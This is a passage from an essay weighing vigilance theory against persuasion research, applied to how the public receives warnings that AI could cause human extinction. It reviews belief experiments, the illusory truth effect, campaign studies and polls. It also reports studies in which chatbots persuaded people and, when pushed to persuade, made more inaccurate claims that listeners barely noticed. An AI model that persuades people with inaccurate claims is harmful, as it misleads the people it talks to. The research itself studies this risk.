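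A simple calculation shows how strong this reasoning can be. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss if it strikes someone unprepared, and *c* the cost of a precaution that would prevent the loss. Ignoring the warning has an expected cost of *pL*, so the precaution is worth taking when:

p > c/L

If a loss would be 1,000 times the cost of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1 per cent. A hearer can therefore think a warning is very unlikely to be true and still have good reason to act on it.

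Warnings of greater disasters usually sound less plausible, which makes a plausibility check more likely to reject them, but greater disasters also justify precautions at a lower probability. Human extinction is the extreme case, because the loss would be so large that almost any probability would seem to justify some precaution.

A hearer who always reasoned this way would be easy to exploit, since anyone could demand a sacrifice by inventing a large enough disaster. It makes sense to be more suspicious of alarming claims from people who benefit from alarm. Some precautions are also harder to take than others. Avoiding a plant is easy, but halting the development of AI would not be. And the inequality is a rule for deciding when to act, not what to believe. Fessler and colleagues make the further psychological claim that the difference in stakes affects belief itself.

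To test whether people believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits, Fessler and colleagues wrote two versions of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) illustrates this kind of framing with the statements that 5 per cent of heart attacks are lethal and that 95 per cent are not. Each participant in Fessler and colleagues' study saw only one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. Among 202 American volunteers, the average rating was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits. A repeat with 977 people gave 4.59 and 4.16. People who saw the world as dangerous showed a slightly larger difference, though the link was very weak.

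The researchers also looked for the bias in urban legends and supernatural beliefs. Seven students judged whether each of 220 urban legends described a hazard, a benefit or both, and they identified hazards about three times as often as benefits. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the ratio was about 1.5 to 1. Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that these collections cannot show whether frightening stories spread because people believe them or because they are gripping and memorable.

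A difference of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is modest, and it concerned ordinary facts presented as news. An effect of this size might help a warning that a hearer already finds fairly plausible, but it seems unlikely to make a hearer believe one they consider absurd. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* describes the cost asymmetry as influencing belief when the source stays the same, so the asymmetry does not replace judgements about the speaker.

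### Danger as a sign of competence

Boyer and Parren tested whether warnings also improve people's opinion of the speaker. American participants read two descriptions of the same product or trip, supposedly written by different company employees, and chose which author seemed more competent. The descriptions were nearly identical, but one mentioned a danger, such as leeches on a trek through the Amazon. The other contained a neutral detail in the first study and an unpleasant but less dangerous one in the next two. The table leaves out participants who finished too quickly to have read the texts.

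| Study and topic | Chose the author who mentioned danger | Chose the other author |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Amazon trek | 73.0% | 21.6% |
| 1: computer program | 68.5% | 26.1% |
| 1: stew recipe | 55.9% | 40.5% |
| 2: Amazon trek | 71.3% | 24.8% |
| 2: computer program | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| 2: stew recipe | 60.5% | 34.9% |
| 3: washing machine | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| 3: nappies | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 3: seaside resort | 42.5% | 57.5% |

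The preference disappeared for nappies and the resort, where people in a pretest had seen little difference in danger between the two versions. This suggests that participants were responding to danger rather than to bad news in general. The researchers set the chance level at one third because participants could also answer "don't know". Very few did, so one half is a fairer baseline, and against it the first result for the stew recipe could be due to chance.

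In a fourth study, participants read the descriptions one at a time and rated their usefulness from 1 to 7. The first description they read scored about the same whether it mentioned a danger (5.4) or not (5.5). Mentioning a danger gave a description an advantage only when participants could compare it with one that didn't. A fifth study found that mentioning danger made authors seem more competent and less pleasant, but not consistently more honest.

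Boyer and Parren avoided outlandish claims because many participants would have rejected them outright. They expect the effect to be at least as strong for more serious threats, provided that people believe the threat is real. Their experiments therefore support the idea that an AI scientist who points out a believable danger will look more competent than a colleague who leaves it out. The experiments do not show that an extinction warning would have the same effect on someone who finds extinction absurd.

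The researchers also speculate that people rarely test information about danger, so someone who gives a false warning may keep the reputation they gained from it. For example, a person who avoids a plant because they were told it was poisonous never finds out that it was safe.

### Could any evidence count against the theory?

Critics can object that the distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs makes vigilance theory untestable. If people reject an absurd claim, the plausibility check worked. If they accept it, a defender can call the belief reflective and say that little depended on it. If the belief is harmful, the defender can say that it was intuitive, like the belief in bloodletting, or that it brought social rewards. Together, these replies could explain almost any false belief.

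Mercier has found no good explanation for homoeopathy's popularity in France, though he asked readers of his book for one. He notes that the remedies are painless and fairly cheap, and that most users turn to conventional medicine when they need it. This at least fits the prediction that people accept false claims more readily when being wrong does them little harm.

To be testable, the theory has to say in advance which beliefs are reflective, and it needs evidence beyond whether people profess them. Several kinds of behaviour would indicate that a belief is intuitive:

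- *Costly action.* The believer accepts a serious loss to act on the belief, even when nobody is watching.
- *Matching emotion.* Someone who believes they are in danger is afraid, and someone who believes they are safe is not.
- *Unprompted use.* The belief affects decisions in other areas of life without a reminder.
- *Lack of surprise.* Events that fit the belief do not astonish the believer. Mercier expects that people who had actually seen Kim teleport would have been shocked.

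One test of whether people really hold a belief is whether they act on it without being prompted. Some religious behaviour fails this test. Deepak Malhotra found that Christians respond more generously to appeals for charity on Sundays than on other days. But failing the test doesn't prove that a belief is insincere, because people also forget things they sincerely believe when nothing reminds them.

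Other religious behaviour seems to rest on intuitive beliefs. In medieval trials by ordeal, a defendant might have to pick a stone out of boiling water, and the court expected God to protect the innocent from injury. According to the economist Peter Leeson, many defendants confessed to avoid the ordeal, but a surprisingly high proportion of those who went through with it were acquitted. He suggests that priests secretly made the ordeal safer for people who seemed confident. If he is right, defendants who chose the ordeal risked injury because they believed God would protect them. A vigilance theorist could answer that they had ordinary evidence for this belief, because they had seen other people pass.

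Levy rejects the idea that there are different kinds of belief. He thinks ordinary belief, together with a good deal of insincerity, can explain why people fail to act on what they profess. Another philosopher, Neil Van Leeuwen, maintains in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, a reply to Levy, that religious credence and factual belief are distinct attitudes.

Levy argues that people often fail to act on a belief because they do not know what it requires of them. Someone may sincerely believe that all people are equal and still be unsure what to do about it. This is especially common when people accept an expert's statement without the knowledge needed to draw conclusions from it. They can also be reasonable in resisting counterarguments, since they may assume that the experts have already considered them.

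Many other people do not mean what they tell researchers. Levy and his colleagues asked people whether the Canadian military was secretly breeding an army of super-intelligent giant raccoons. Of the 104 who said yes, 68 per cent also said that man-made global warming was a hoax, compared with 14 per cent of the 940 who said no. Those who said yes made up a tenth of the sample but about a third of the people who called global warming a hoax. Some of them may have been unusually credulous rather than joking, but the result shows that a small group can inflate the apparent support for a strange belief.

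Insincerity cannot fully explain why so few professed believers act. Levy estimates from polls that several hundred thousand people who professed to believe in Pizzagate lived within easy driving distance of Washington. One man went to the restaurant with a rifle in December 2016, saying he wanted to free the children. Lopez and Hillygus flagged 55 per cent of professed believers in their survey as probably insincere. If the same share applied near Washington, well over 100,000 apparently sincere believers would still have done nothing, although the theory named the building where children were supposedly suffering. Levy suggests that some of them had become absorbed in a fantasy and wrongly thought they believed it. It is hard to see how such a person would behave differently from someone with a reflective belief.

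Inaction is even harder to interpret when a belief does not suggest a particular action. A person who tells a pollster that AI could cause human extinction and then carries on as usual may hold the belief reflectively, may not mean it, or may be worried but not know how to help.

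## Where vigilance theory and persuasion research predict different things

If vigilance theory can explain almost any false belief after the fact, the fairest test is a case where persuasion research predicts a different result in advance. The two differ on whether people automatically believe what they hear, how inattention affects them, whether repetition makes an absurd claim more believable, and how much a message sent to millions can change opinion.

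### Do people believe first and doubt afterwards?

Daniel Gilbert took from Spinoza the idea that understanding a statement means accepting it, if only for a moment, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. Descartes had thought that people could hold an idea in mind without judging it and decide later whether to believe it. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compared the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so that a new novel looks like non-fiction until a librarian has read it.

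The two views predict the same beliefs unless something interrupts the hearer's thinking. If Spinoza was right, people who are interrupted should mistake false statements for true ones but not the reverse. The main persuasion models don't claim that acceptance is automatic, but they do treat using one's own knowledge to reject a message as slow and effortful. Vigilance theory predicts that an interruption will matter only when hearers know nothing relevant to the statement or have no reason to care about it.

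In the Hopi experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas read 28 statements about invented words, most of them followed by a verdict of true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the verdict appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they classified each statement as true, false, seen without a verdict, or never seen.

| What the students remembered | No tone | Tone |
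|---|---|---|
| True statements, correctly as true | 55% | 58% |
| False statements, correctly as false | 55% | 35% |
| True statements, wrongly as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements, wrongly as true | 21% | 33% |

The pattern fits Spinoza's account, but the data are limited. Each student saw only two false statements with a tone, and the rise from 21 to 33 per cent narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

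Sperber and colleagues suggest that students who missed the verdict may have guessed "true" because somebody had asserted the statement. Gilbert and his co-authors had anticipated a similar objection. When students saw statements that had not appeared before, they labelled 8 per cent of them false and only 3 per cent true, so they had no general habit of guessing "true". They were also no slower to classify the interrupted statements, as they should have been if they were unsure. These results answer only part of the objection, because nobody had asserted the new statements, and guesses about them don't show how people guess about statements that somebody did assert.

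Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, kept the interruptions but replaced the Hopi words with statements about people. Twenty Princeton students saw faces, each paired with a statement marked true or false. Some statements reveal little if they are false, such as that a person drinks tea for breakfast. Others reveal a good deal, such as that a person owns a television, because someone without one is unusual. Interruptions made students misremember false statements as true only when the falsity told them little about the person.

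Their other experiment tested how people treat a statement before they know whether it is true. Sixteen students read a statement, then decided quickly whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought its meaning to mind. After reading that a man "thinks that things turn out for the best", for example, students should recognise "optimist" quickly if they believe the statement. For statements of this kind, students took an average of 626 milliseconds to recognise the word when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they did not yet know.

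A follower of Spinoza could say that the students briefly accepted the false statements and corrected themselves within the four seconds they had to read. This explanation is weaker for the statements without a verdict, because nothing prompted a correction. The samples were very small, and the experiment did not measure how long people can keep an open mind.

Background knowledge also affects how readily people reject false statements. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, pointed out that Gilbert's participants had no beliefs about Hopi vocabulary that a statement could contradict. In their own experiments, people with relevant knowledge rejected false assertions efficiently, even while doing a second task. In a task unrelated to meaning, reading something false also interfered with responding "yes", and reading something true interfered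 with responding "no". The participants seem to have judged whether the statements were true without intending to.

Richter and colleagues call this process "epistemic monitoring". It takes little effort because it uses knowledge that is already in mind or comes to mind easily, which is very close to Sperber and colleagues' account of the plausibility check. An earlier finding by Murray Singer illustrates the process. People who had read that Dorothy poured water on a bonfire and the fire grew hotter were then quicker to answer whether water extinguishes fire. They had apparently recalled that fact while making sense of the story.

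Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, participants mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false. When the statements were implausible, participants more often mistook true ones for false. Vigilance theory, unlike automatic acceptance, predicts this reversal. The researchers presented the study as a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a full report.

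The best support for Gilbert comes from an experiment he published with Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone in 1993. People read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some sentences as false. Those who were under time pressure or had a second task recommended prison terms that leaned towards the false information. Whether a sentence was false mattered in this task, though only to an imaginary defendant. But the readers knew nothing else about the suspect, and they could not turn the false statements into true ones by negating them, so knowledge may protect people from false information more than high stakes do.

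In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum still maintains that people cannot consider a proposition without believing it. This could be true of an initial state that people correct almost at once. But automatic acceptance explains what hearers end up believing only when they have no way to test a statement, and vigilance theory explains the other cases better.

The protection that Richter and colleagues describe requires knowledge that is accessible, certain and relevant. Most people have such knowledge about water and fire, but few have it about future AI systems. Someone who feels certain, rightly or wrongly, that software is harmless may reject an extinction warning within a moment of reading it. A person with no firm beliefs about AI has nothing to trigger a quick rejection.

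### What inattention does

Dual-process models predict that people who think less about a message will depend more on who sent it. Students did this in the 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman when the proposed exam would not affect them. An impressive source should therefore persuade a distracted listener fairly easily.

Mercier expects distracted people mostly to keep the opinions they already have. He thinks humans began stubborn and became more open as better checks made it safer to accept information, so someone too tired or busy to use those checks should fall back on the older stubbornness.

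Distraction reduces people's capacity to think about a message, even when they find the topic relevant. In 1976, Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested its effects by having students listen to a message while recording where the letter X flashed on a screen. Distraction made strong arguments less persuasive, as Mercier would expect, but it made weak arguments more persuasive. The dual-process explanation is that distraction disrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise provoke, including the favourable thoughts that help a strong argument and the objections that would defeat a weak one. Mercier's prediction cannot easily explain why weak arguments became more persuasive.

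The evidence fits vigilance theory better when people already have an opinion. Richter and colleagues describe experiments by Duane Wegener, Petty and others in which people's beliefs withstood a persuasive message even though the topic did not involve them personally and they had a second task to do. The researchers suggested that people can use their own attitude as a quick cue for rejecting a message. This is consistent with Trouche and colleagues' finding that hurried participants discounted advice as much as the others did. Petty himself took part in the work with Wegener, so persuasion research evidently allows that people can resist a message without thinking hard about it.

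Vigilance theory and dual-process models also differ over how a source and an argument combine. The original dual-process account predicts that people who care little about a topic will respond to the source and largely ignore the argument. Hahn, Harris and Corner tested this in 2009 with fictitious scenarios in which participants had nothing at stake. According to Collins and colleagues, participants considered both the source and the content, and the effect of one depended on the other.

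A small calculation shows why a rational hearer would behave like this. Suppose a hearer is 50 per cent sure of a claim. A strong argument would add 40 percentage points and a weak one 10 if the source were perfectly reliable, but neither would add anything if it were completely unreliable. If the hearer is unsure whether the source is reliable, the change in belief is the probability that it is, multiplied by the points the argument would add coming from a reliable source.

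| Probability that the source is reliable | Strong argument | Weak argument | Difference the argument makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +36 points | +9 points | 27 points |
| 0.2 | +8 points | +2 points | 6 points |

An argument's quality matters much more when the hearer trusts its source, so the two numbers in the last column differ. They would be equal if the effects of source and argument simply added together. A Bayesian hearer should show this interaction, and Collins and colleagues say that participants' behaviour matched it at least qualitatively.

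The result counts against the view that people rely on either the source or the argument but not both, and against later versions of Petty and Cacioppo's model that add the two together. It is less of a problem for Chaiken's model, which already lets them interact. It also doesn't contradict the 1981 finding that people give the source relatively more weight when they care less about the issue.

Persuasion research therefore better predicts the effects of distraction, though Mercier is right that inattention leaves many existing opinions intact. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to distract people with firm views and people with none, vary the source, and measure how far each group's opinions moved. For a headline about extinction glimpsed on a phone, the two accounts would disagree mainly about readers who have never thought about the subject. Dual-process models predict that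 a famous name will sway these readers, while Mercier expects them to scroll past without changing their minds.

### Does repetition make absurd claims believable?

People tend to rate statements as truer when they are repeated, which psychologists call the "illusory truth effect". The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If so, repetition should make any claim seem truer, however implausible.

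If the plausibility check blocks claims that contradict what a hearer firmly believes, vigilance theory seems to predict that repeating such a claim should make no difference. Hearing it again from the same source adds no evidence for it. In Gilbert and colleagues' third study, merely reading a false statement made people more likely to think it true later, but the statements described an imaginary animal, about which nobody had any beliefs.

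In a more demanding test published in 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that repetition did not make people more likely to believe extremely implausible statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square. But it did make them rate false news headlines as more accurate, even when the headlines clashed with their politics or were labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. This suggested that repetition makes a claim more believable as long as the claim is at least slightly plausible.

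Lisa Fazio, Rand and Pennycook challenged that conclusion in 2019. They argued that an effect on absurd statements may exist but be hard to see, because nearly everyone rates such statements at the bottom of the scale. Suppose people call a statement true when their sense of its plausibility passes some threshold, and that this sense varies between people along a bell curve. Let repetition raise it by a fifth of a standard deviation for every statement:

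- If half of people would call the statement true at first hearing, about 58 per cent will do so after the repetition, a gain of 8 points.
- If 1 per cent would call it true at first, about 1.7 per cent will do so afterwards, a gain of less than one point.

The psychological effect is the same in both cases, but an ordinary experiment would detect only the larger gain. When Fazio and colleagues allowed for this, they found repetition affected plausible and implausible statements alike.

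In 2022, Doris Lacassagne, Jérémy Béna and Olivier Corneille again tested highly implausible statements, such as the claim that the Earth is square. They repeated the statements several times instead of once and found a small increase in how true people rated them.

If that increase is real, familiarity can make even absurd claims slightly more likely to pass the plausibility check. Repetition would then raise the prior that a hearer brings to the next warning. The check would still mostly work, since someone who goes from thinking a claim 1 per cent likely to 2 per cent likely still disbelieves it.

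A vigilance theorist could explain the effect by arguing that familiarity is usually a reasonable guide to truth. True statements circulate widely, and a hearer who finds a claim familiar may no longer remember whether they heard it from one person or ten. But that explanation came after the results, whereas persuasion researchers predicted that repetition would make claims more convincing without any new evidence. Hearers who weighed only evidence should not have been swayed by repetition.

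None of these experiments shows that repetition can turn firm disbelief into belief. They also use statements with no speaker, whereas public warnings come from identifiable people. A listener who hears the same person predict catastrophe every week may find the idea more familiar but trust the person less.

### How far campaigns move people

Mercier argues that mass persuasion almost never changes public opinion much, because a campaign reaches strangers who have little reason to trust it and cannot argue back. Persuasion research makes no single prediction about the size of the effect, but it began with experiments, such as Hovland and Weiss's, that changed opinions substantially.

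Political campaigns provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Campaigns that reached voters long before polling day sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before the election. Contact worked better in primaries and in votes on single issues, where people cannot simply follow their party.

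Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested whether the average effect of political advertisements concealed strong effects on some people. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments in which a total of 34,000 people watched political advertisements. The effects were small regardless of who had paid for the advertisement, what it said or which party the viewer supported. These were survey experiments, so the participants at least saw the advertisements, which many voters at home would have ignored.

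Mercier would expect these small effects, but they do not refute dual-process models. Voters in a presidential election have already heard a great deal about the candidates, and most identify with a party, so a model in which strong attitudes resist change can also predict small effects. Neither set of studies tested a claim that was new to its audience, and a warning about AI may be new to many people who hear it.

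### What AI persuaders reveal

Recent experiments with chatbots have shifted people's opinions much more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models that was trying to persuade them. Averaged across the conditions tested, a conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

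The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes conflicting results on tailoring. Matz and colleagues had found that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The review also cites experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts.

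The success of facts over psychological technique fits Mercier's theory. The comparison with written messages also supports his view that discussion persuades better than one-way communication. Conversations with two OpenAI models shifted opinion 41 and 52 per cent more than 200-word messages by the same models. Those figures imply that the written messages still shifted opinion by about 7 points, far more than campaigns achieve. However, the participants were in a paid survey, reported their opinions straight away, and were considering policies on which many had no strong view.

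Between October 2025 and May 2026, some of the same researchers ran experiments comparing AI with skilled people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They recruited persuaders ranging from members of the public to world debating champions, and offered the best of them up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The table shows the change in opinion compared with a neutral chat.

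| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, in the experiments with debaters | 13.9 |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI systems also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Among both human and AI persuaders, groups that made more claims persuaded more.

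We don't yet know why extra claims help, and the answer would help us choose between the accounts. People might weigh each claim as a further reason, which would fit vigilance theory. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people may treat the number of claims itself as a sign of a strong case, the kind of cue Petty and colleagues described when they criticised Chaiken's experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

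One dual-process prediction failed, at least on a first test. Petty and Cacioppo hold that opinions formed with little thought fade faster than those formed with care. AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to find objections, and if so, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders had. However, the researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up, and both remaining effects were so small that the shares are imprecise.

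### Persuasive messages that were less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the settings the researchers identified as most persuasive, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

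Falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims gave a model an advantage after they controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong.

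The 2026 experiments are awkward for vigilance theory because people noticed so little of the inaccuracy in what they were told. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned something.

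A defender of the theory can reply that the plausibility check was never meant to catch wrong statistics on subjects the hearer knows little about. If most of a stranger's claims are true, accepting them may still be a good policy. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the theory's scope. Vigilance may stop people from believing that the Earth is square, yet do little to protect them from a fluent speaker whose figures are plausible but wrong.

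The check on benevolence also seems to have had little effect, since people changed their opinions in response to an anonymous stranger who was plainly arguing for one side. They may have been less vigilant because nothing important depended on their answer. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people had a little money at stake, because they could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the effect had disappeared.

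### How real is the rivalry?

Vigilance theory and persuasion research conflict less than their slogans suggest. Both allow for audiences who care about being right and resist claims that contradict their beliefs, so both fit the findings that campaigns have small effects, facts persuade, and settled opinions are hard to change.

A few results favour one account over the other. Vigilance theory, or something close to it such as Richter and colleagues' epistemic monitoring, predicts that people can reject a false statement without effort when they have the relevant knowledge. Dual-process models give no reason to expect this, since they treat such rejection as effortful. Persuasion research predicts that distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive and that repetition makes a claim more believable without adding any evidence for it. A vigilance theorist can explain both results, but only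 by accepting that the checks need attention and sometimes respond to uninformative cues.

The multiplicative interaction between source credibility and argument strength is not unique to either vigilance theory or persuasion research. Bayesian models predict it, and they also predict that people will lose trust in a speaker who says something unlikely. Vigilance theory predicts the same loss of trust, while dual-process models can accommodate it more easily than they can predict it.

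Much of the remaining disagreement is about what each theory is meant to explain. Persuasion research catalogues the conditions under which attitudes change, so it explains the effects of distraction and repetition well. Vigilance theory explains why people should be hard to mislead, so it works better for claims that contradict what people firmly know than for claims that nobody in the audience can check. A warning that AI could cause extinction can be either kind of claim, depending on how sure a listener already is about what machines can do.

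## How the public receives the claim that AI could cause extinction

Most people have only a rough idea of what AI can do. Vigilance theory suggests how they should react when someone tells them it could end humanity. The four predictions below are inferences from a general theory of communication, not predictions taken from Sperber or Mercier:

- *Doubt.* People should doubt the claim if nothing they already believe about AI supports it.
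- *Little effect of bare assertion.* Hearing that experts believe the claim should move doubters only slightly.
- *More effect of arguments and events.* An argument can bring to mind beliefs that make extinction seem less far-fetched. An event in the news can change what people believe about AI without requiring them to trust anyone's forecast.
- *Agreement without action.* People who accept the claim may hold it as a reflective belief, which would have little effect on what they do.

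### Possible, likely or worrying

Between about a quarter and two-thirds of Americans accept some version of the claim, depending on what pollsters ask. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported one by Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) described a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Two YouGov figures come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) and YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

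| Pollster and date | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Public First, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
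| YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |

Most people do not dismiss the idea that AI could cause extinction. Public First surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and France. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 22 and 33 per cent, depending on the country, saw a very low risk or none. If most people found the idea absurd, far more would have given those answers.

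The others' answers are harder to interpret, because someone might call a 5 per cent chance of extinction a high risk but not worry about a 5 per cent chance of losing their job. Even so, extinction came last among the risks in the Ipsos poll. Some 73 per cent of people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

The Argument and YouGov both asked whether the outcome was likely, and their results differ by 26 points. The difference probably comes mostly from the wording and the samples, since opinion is unlikely to have halved in seven months during which other polls found growing unease about AI. Some people may also agree with any statement that sounds reasonable. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61 per cent of people in the same YouGov survey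 thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 53 per cent thought the outcome likely, and the two figures add up to 114, at least 14 per cent must have called both likely. The two beliefs are compatible, because a machine need not be cleverer than people to kill them, but the combination is unusual.

A person who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely can still be concerned about it, because it would be so terrible, so questions about concern measure something different from questions about likelihood. YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and found 43 per cent very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the figure was 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. Answers also depend on what the question brings to mind. In 2023, YouGov found slightly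 less concern about human extinction in general than about extinction from AI, even though the first includes the second.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated from a 2023 survey that 22 per cent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Wilson notes in *Effective AI Outreach* that 72 per cent in the same survey said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 4 per cent considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 per cent who chose nuclear war.

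### The probabilities people give

When researchers ask the public for a probability, the answers are surprisingly high. In one Rethink Priorities poll, the median answer was 15 per cent, and only 13 per cent of people put the chance at zero. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The survey asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". The median answer was 11 per cent and the average was 24 per cent.

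AI researchers gave lower figures when they answered a similar question in 2023. Their median was 5 per cent and their average 16.2 per cent, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The questions are not identical, but on these figures a typical expert gives a lower estimate than a typical member of the public, which is the opposite of what people who warn about AI usually assume.

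These numbers vary with the answer format, however. People in the AI Impacts survey gave much lower probabilities when they chose from ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. The organisers suspect that the buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable. People evidently had no settled probability in mind and came up with one when asked. This fits the idea that a hearer's prior depends on whatever the claim brings to mind, but it means that a poll figure of 11 or 15 per cent is a poor guide to how someone will react to an actual warning.

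It is hard to use polls to test the prediction that people without supporting beliefs should doubt the claim, because pollsters rarely ask what else people believe about AI, so the evidence is indirect. In the late 2024 survey, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, 13 points more than in the public as a whole. But YouGov found in March 2026 that people who had worked in the technology industry were hardly more concerned than others about a technology ending the human race (43 against 41 per cent). Worrying about AI may also lead people to say they know a lot about it.

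### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In its first poll on the Center for AI Safety's statement, Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. The organisation then put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fall under several.

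| What the objection is about | Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| The claim | AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| The claim | People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| The claim | AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The claim | The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| The claim | AI has no physical body | 0.6% |
| The priority | Other problems matter more | 36% |
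| The priority, in most cases | AI brings benefits | 9% |

The statement ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most common written objection was that those dangers, or climate change, were more serious or more immediate. This objection does not contradict the factual claim, because someone can believe that AI might cause extinction without thinking it is as urgent as nuclear war.

In many of the other comments, people compared the claim with what they already believed about computers. Some wrote that AI can do only what people program it to do, or that companies already control it completely because chatbots filter out illegal content. Others seemed to reject the claim because of AI's present limits, though the 2023 statement does not say that existing systems could kill everyone. Vigilance theory predicts this kind of doubt, since the statement offers no argument or evidence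 against such beliefs.

The recurring themes do not include doubts about the signatories' competence or honesty. Vigilance theory allows for this, because a hearer who finds a claim implausible can reject it without thinking about who made it. But the researchers asked people about the statement, not its signatories, so people had little reason to mention distrust. Distrust may matter more when people read the warning in a news story about the head of an AI company.

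The comments have other weaknesses as evidence. The participants came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and those who disagreed had a median age of 30. Younger people were much more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43 against 28 per cent), so an older sample might have produced a different list. People may also have come up with their reasons after deciding that they disagreed.

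### A bare warning compared with an argument

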